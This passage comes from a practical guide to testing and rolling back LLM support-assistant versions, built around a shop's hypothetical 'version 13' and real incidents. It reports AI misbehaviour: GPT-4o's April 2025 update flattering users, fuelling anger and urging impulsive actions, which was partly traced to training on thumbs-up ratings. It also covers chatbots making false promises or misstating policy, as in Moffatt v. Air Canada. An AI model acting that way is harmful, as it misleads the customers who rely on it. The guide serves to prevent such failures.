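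These results are encouraging but come from only ten comparisons with V0. With ten points, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The later versions could also do things that V0 could not, such as replace a lost card, which should improve their results on almost any measure. The comparison therefore shows that the offline tests detect large improvements, but not that they can rank two versions whose failure rates differ by 2 points, like versions 12 and 13.

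Nubank also used the same offline scores to exclude unpromising variants from the comparison, so nobody knows how often the judges rejected a variant that customers would have liked. A team could find out by occasionally giving a low-scoring but safe variant to 1% of its customers. Nubank was also evaluating its own system, and no independent team has repeated the comparison.

The bank's other assistants show that an offline gain does not translate into satisfaction at a fixed rate:

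| Assistant | Fall in offline failures | Rise in satisfaction score | Rise in self-service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | 20 to 25 points | 37 points | 29 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points | 2.9 points |
| Credit limits | 15.0 and 11.3 points on two checks | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |

Satisfaction rose most for the debt assistant, although its offline failures fell least. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the assistants have different judges and started from different levels. But a team predicting satisfaction with the debt assistant from the card-delivery results would have expected a rise of about 6 points instead of 40.

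At Meta, Li and colleagues also found that they could not read changes in their offline score directly as changes in live engagement. They fitted a formula to convert one into the other using information available before a launch, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher, equal or lower tier than the live model. When the tiers differed, much of the correction came from this tier label rather than from the replies.

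The shop can start its own record with version 13. The replay predicted a failure rate 2 points above version 12's. If experts score 300 live suggestions from each version during the canary, the margin of error on the difference will be about 4.6 points. That is too large for one release to confirm or refute the forecast. After ten releases, the shop will have about as many comparisons as Nubank.

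## Rolling back a bad version

Suppose that on the third day of the canary, an agent notices that a reply suggested by version 13 promises a customer a new kettle by Friday, although none is in stock. This situation never arose in the replay. The engineers may need days to find the cause and test a fix. Meanwhile, the shop can return its customers to version 12, which takes minutes if the shop has prepared for it.

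Companies seem to need rollbacks often. CX Dive reports that in a May 2026 survey of more than 2,500 senior managers at large companies by Sinch, a messaging vendor, three quarters of the companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent. Nearly a third named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, 22% cited invented answers or risk to the brand, and 16% cited being unable to diagnose the fault. Sinch counted permanent shutdowns together with rollbacks and has services to sell, so the exact share deserves little weight.

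### Deciding and switching

The team should write down what will trigger a rollback before the release, when nobody is yet defending the new version. The shop's list might look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of suggestions fail to appear for five minutes | Return all traffic to version 12 | Software |
| One confirmed case of a customer seeing another's data | Return all traffic to version 12 | Duty manager |
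| The running score for complaints reaches 20 | Return all traffic to version 12 | Duty manager |
| One confirmed promise that the shop cannot keep | Stop widening, read every recent draft on that subject, then decide | Duty manager |

The duty manager needs the authority to roll back a version alone, at night if necessary, and without knowing the cause of the problem. Releasing version 13 again should require approval from the head of customer service. The shop can accept weaker evidence for a rollback than for a release, because an unnecessary rollback delays an improvement by a few days, while a late one leaves more customers with bad replies.

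Once the duty manager decides, the work goes in this order:

1. An engineer changes the routing so that version 12 answers every new conversation.
2. The team checks the version number on new log entries, because some servers may still be using the old routing.
3. Someone runs the reported case again on the live system and watches whether the errors or complaints that set off the rollback decline.
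4. The team lists every conversation in which version 13 wrote a reply, and finds the customers who need a correction.
5. The engineers block the faulty change from later releases until it has passed the gates.

During a canary, version 12 is still serving most customers. After full release, someone has to keep version 12 ready to take over again, as Airbnb did with its old assistant throughout its migration.

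Intercom sells a support agent called Fin to other companies, and its published accounts of faults show the value of the first and last steps. On 21 April 2026, a code change made Fin depend on model files that were not yet on the live servers. According to Intercom (2026), Fin could not answer reliably from 09:57 UTC. Engineers reverted the change at 10:21, and Fin was fully working by 10:24.

Another write-up from Intercom describes a database fault that a deployment exposed on the same day. Errors rose to over 11,000 an hour within 12 minutes and stopped as soon as engineers rolled the deployment back. They returned because a later bundle of changes included the same one. The change had not touched any database code, and Intercom was still working out how it had caused the errors when the write-up came out. Waiting for an explanation before rolling back would have made the outage much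 longer.

### How many conversations a fault reaches

Software errors show up within minutes, but a polite, false promise may go unnoticed for days. The exposure depends on three numbers:

exposed conversations = conversations per day × share on the new version × days until traffic is back

The shop has about 5,700 conversations a day. If it notices a fault after three days and rolls back immediately, the fault could have affected about 860 conversations in a canary release at 5% of traffic, or about 17,000 at full release. Most of those customers got an acceptable reply. If 2% of refund conversations ended with a promise of an out-of-stock item, about two customers received that promise during the canary, compared with 34 at full release.

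A small canary also makes the fault harder to notice. At 5% of traffic, the false promise would appear about once every two days, and an agent who sees it only once may take it for a one-off mistake.

More conversations can go through the faulty version during the rollback. If that version was fully released and traffic moved back evenly over a full day, the rollback would add another 2,900 to the total.

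### Choosing how much to undo

A full rollback restores all of version 12, which the shop has already tested. It is the right choice when the harm is serious or the cause is unknown, even though it also removes any improvements in version 13.

If the team knows which component caused the problem, it can revert only that one. The engineer's blog tianpan.co (2026) advises restoring the prompt, but not the model or tools, when the prompt is at fault. This is quick and keeps the other improvements. But version 13's model with version 12's refund instructions is a new bundle, so the shop should do this only if it has already replayed the conversations with that combination.

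A setting is often the easiest part of a version to restore, once somebody notices the mistake. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a change on 10 January 2026 that shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two levels. The change also shortened the thinking time at the "Extended" level by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later.

An emergency line in the instructions, such as "do not promise a replacement or a delivery date", can limit the harm during a slower rollback, but it is a poor substitute for one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that such instructions are easy to modify but influence replies less than further training does. The new line is also an untested change to the whole prompt, like the length limit that Anthropic had to withdraw from Claude Code. If the shop can return to version 12 in minutes, it doesn't need to take that risk.

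Switching suggestions off is right when no available version is safe, for example because the order lookup returns other customers' data to every version. If a draft saves an agent one minute, switching off all drafts adds about 670 hours of work a week for the shop, enough for 18 full-time agents. Switching them off for refunds alone adds 67 hours. A company whose software sends replies automatically would need people to write the replies instead, and may not have enough.

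A new feature has no earlier version to return to. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a Google Earth feature that lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool that lasted a week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI carried out a much larger rollback in ChatGPT after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank for a company's description of its own mistake. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, compared it to a good report on an outage.

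The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed datasets, checked its safety, had experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users. The model generally did well on the datasets, and the users seemed to like it, but some of the experts reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked the experts to check for it, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the dataset results and user data than to the experts' unease, and released the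 model.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from early use and feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed ChatGPT's instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI took a day over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

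The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had also been trained to earn. Flattery can raise those ratings, so a model that flatters people will do well in such a trial. The shop would repeat the mistake if it trained version 14 on the drafts agents accept and then judged it by how many of its drafts they accept.

OpenAI also went from a small trial to all users within two days, which left little time for anyone to raise doubts. A week at 5% of users would have exposed far fewer people, although OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the pattern with fewer users.

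One expert's vague doubt need not always block a release, since experts will sometimes dislike a harmless change of tone. But OpenAI could have turned the doubt into a test. If a reviewer at the shop finds version 13 "a bit eager", the team can take a day or two to ask for three examples, write 50 messages that are likely to prompt the same behaviour, and compare both versions on them.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

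OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI did add the tests. The GPT-5 card, published that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score in training GPT-5. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the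 model. In May, emotional reliance had been a research topic outside the release process. Sycophancy remained a problem, however. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a description of a May 2026 update that still lists sycophancy among its improvements.

It is less clear whether poor test results block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may run tests that it does not publish. The report also describes a significant regression in long simulated conversations about self-harm, with acceptable replies falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI still released the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users.

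This decision resembles the one OpenAI had promised not to repeat, except that this trial measured harmful replies rather than approval, and the simulated users were deliberately difficult. Still, a trial needs a great many conversations to detect a rise in something rare, and OpenAI gives no figures for this one with its decision. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

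The release notes have become more informative. The March 2026 notes covered a change as small as using fewer teasing phrases at the end of replies. However, they mentioned only improvements, while a June 2025 voice update came with a list of known limitations.

According to the notes, OpenAI also rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was supposed to improve the length of replies.

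### What remains after a rollback

A rollback changes only what the system writes next. Customers have already read the earlier messages and may have acted on them. Restoring an older version does not bring back customers who have cancelled. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the support AI for Cursor, a coding assistant, set off a wave of cancellations.

The shop therefore has to find the people affected. After three days at full release, the log holds about 17,000 conversations with version 13, of which about 1,700 concern refunds. A program can pick out the refund conversations about items that were out of stock at the time. If 90 remain, a person can read them all in an afternoon. That person should check the message the agent sent, because some agents will have removed the promise from the draft.

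In May 2026, a change spoiled the answers of Wolfia's chat agent and questionnaire software for about 15 minutes. The company restored the earlier versions and began repairing the affected answers automatically, according to Wolfia's *Degraded AI answer quality* (2026). Such repairs work for a questionnaire nobody has submitted yet, but a customer who has already read a wrong reply, such as "your kettle will arrive on Friday", needs a second message that admits the mistake.

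Conversations that got no answer also need attention. Pingoru's *Intercom incident* (2026), a copy of Intercom's status messages, describes a database fault that stopped Fin from replying in the US region for about an hour on 14 April. After the fix, Fin answered new conversations and customers who wrote again, and Intercom went back to process conversations from the outage. A shop that reruns conversations must make sure that version 12 does not repeat a refund that version 13 has already paid. Each refund request needs its own identifier so the payment system can reject a second attempt.

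Actions may be only partly reversible. The shop can reinstate a cancelled order if the item is still in stock, but it can't reasonably ask a customer who did nothing wrong to return a refund.

After a rollback, the restored version can still repeat errors from notes that the bad version saved. For example, version 13 might wrongly save the note "customer is owed a replacement kettle". If the team then rolls back to version 12, that version might read the note a week later and repeat the promise. Each note should include the number of the version that wrote it, so that the team can find the suspect notes and delete or correct them.

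Conversations that began under version 13 pose a similar problem because version 12 would have to continue from replies it did not write. tianpan.co recommends recording which version each session started with and letting open sessions finish on it. This is sensible if version 13 was only slow or wordy. If it makes false promises, letting it finish open conversations prolongs the harm, possibly for a week in an email exchange. In that case, the shop should have agents finish those conversations without LLM drafts.

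### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, even if it corrects the chatbot later. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had consulted the airline's website chatbot in November 2022 after a grandmother died. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought return flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the deadline.

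In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the company was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot, and that the link to the correct policy did not remove that responsibility, because customers have no duty to check one page against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and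 fees.

Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision but describes it as a reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal's reasoning rests on the company's responsibility for its website and the customer's reasonable reliance, so it would apply to a language model too. Courts elsewhere could still decide differently.

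Because of the case, the shop has good reason to contact affected customers before they complain. Some may have turned down a refund because they were promised a replacement in a reply suggested by version 13. If the 34 kettles cost £35 each, offering everyone a full refund or a similar kettle would cost about £1,200, probably less than arguing with them.

### When the old version no longer works

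The longer version 13 is live, the less certain it is that version 12 can take over. If the refund tool now requires a reason code, version 12's calls will fail. If the shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14, version 12's instructions may still list 30. The shop can find such problems by running version 12 on a few hundred current cases each week, and by switching a small share of traffic to it once a month as a rehearsal.

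Rolling back can also remove a security fix. Suppose that after releasing version 13, the shop improved its card-number filter to catch numbers written with spaces. Restoring version 12 exactly as recorded would bring back the weaker filter. When the shop introduces the new filter, it should also add it to version 12 and replay the saved conversations through that combination, so that it has a tested fallback.

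Rolling back is harder when the earlier model has been retired. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than ten months after rolling users back to an earlier version of it. When it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT the next month, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

The shop's supplier is withdrawing version 12's model, so the shop will soon lose its fallback. As a replacement, the team could prepare version 13's model with version 12's instructions. That would solve the kettle problem if the cause is the line that offers a choice, but not if the new model writes promises whatever its instructions. In that case the shop would have to switch suggestions off, unless it had a second fallback that used another supplier's model and had also been tested on the saved conversations.

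### Turning the incident into tests

Each confirmed false promise can become a test case if the stored data include the stock level at the time. To pass, the reply must say that the kettle is out of stock and offer a refund or a similar model, and it must not give a delivery date. Testing all 34 near-identical conversations would add little, so the team might keep the five that differ most.

If the engineers then adjust version 14 until it passes those five cases, they have shown only that it handles kettles. It could still suggest replies that promise a discontinued colour, or a replacement at an old price after the price has risen. The team should write cases for these related situations and keep some of them hidden from the engineers, so that they can't pass every case by adding a separate exception for each.

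Even a broad set of cases about replacements mainly prepares the shop for another failure of the same kind. A sycophancy test would not have caught the problems behind OpenAI's next rollbacks and corrections, which included a rise in flagged content from o4-mini and a thinking time that somebody lowered by mistake. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after rolling back a change that had put Thai or Chinese text into some English replies, but that test will not detect a fluent reply with the wrong refund policy.

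The team should also ask why each stage missed the fault. The replay had no customers choosing replacements, so the team could add simulated customers who do. Agents may have corrected the promise in several drafts without reporting it. A daily review of their edits would reveal this. Before each release, experts can spend a few hours testing whatever they think might go wrong, without a checklist.

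Faster detection helps with faults that nobody thought to test for. If the shop noticed problems after one day instead of three, the number of conversations exposed to a fully released bad version would fall from about 17,000 to 5,700.
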